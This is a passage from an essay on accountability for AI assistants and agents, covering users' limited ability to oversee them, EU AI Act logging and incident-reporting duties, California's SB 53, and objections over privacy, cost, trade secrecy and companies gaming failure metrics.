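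This close study of one laboratory can't show how common such failures are, but it supports Passi and Singh's main argument that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it. Otherwise, the user becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Passi and Singh want organisations to insist on access to logs and independent assessment before they adopt an agent. They would also count a result reached by an unsound method as an incident, even if it did no visible harm.

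### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of this kind. "High-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, must log events automatically, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and which known circumstances could make them dangerous. Providers must design these systems for human oversight, collect data on their performance after release, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

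The duty to collect performance data could produce much of the record described above if regulators interpret it strictly. But the Act does not require providers to check a random sample of outputs or to publish failure rates for each version and kind of task. It also does not treat a general assistant as high-risk merely because someone relies on it for everyday questions. The duty of human oversight may add less than it seems to, because people often approve outputs without checking them properly.

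California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers extreme events, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, but not the weeks in which Claude Code wrote worse programs. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries each year, which should help people learn about rare disasters. Without a count of uses, though, the summaries won't show whether any model is becoming safer, and they will give ordinary users almost no help in deciding when to check an answer.

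### Privacy, cost, secrecy and gaming

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because people tell assistants about their health, their money and their employers. A provider could protect them by keeping only a short label for each task and whether the answer was right, but nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If a system fails on photographs that lack a spoon, nobody could find that pattern in a log that records only "food photograph, wrong". A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records only for the random sample, with the users' consent and for a limited time, and labels for everything else. This would make it harder for the provider to search for other cases of a newly reported failure, and people who consent may use the system differently from those who refuse.

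Cost is a smaller problem for large providers. If an expert takes five minutes to check an answer, 10,000 checks take about 830 hours, or roughly five months' work for one person. That is little for a company with millions of customers but far too much for a small firm that has built its own tool. The checks would also have to be repeated after each substantial update, so a provider might release fewer updates or check fewer answers after each one.

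Companies may also object that detailed failure records would reveal trade secrets or show competitors and attackers the system's weaknesses. But the Horizon scandal at the British Post Office is a good reason not to let a supplier alone decide what its users may know. An independent body could hold the records in confidence, as NASA does with pilots' safety reports, and publish only failure rates and warnings. Users would then have to trust that body, but they could judge it by whether its warnings turned out to be right.

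Companies can game any measure that affects their sales. If customers compare incident counts or failure rates, a company can make incidents harder to report, define failure narrowly, steer difficult requests elsewhere, or train its model on the test questions. The best protection is to have someone outside the company draw the sample from real use, after the fact, and decide what counts as a failure. The company can still improve its score by making the system work better on the tasks people actually give it.
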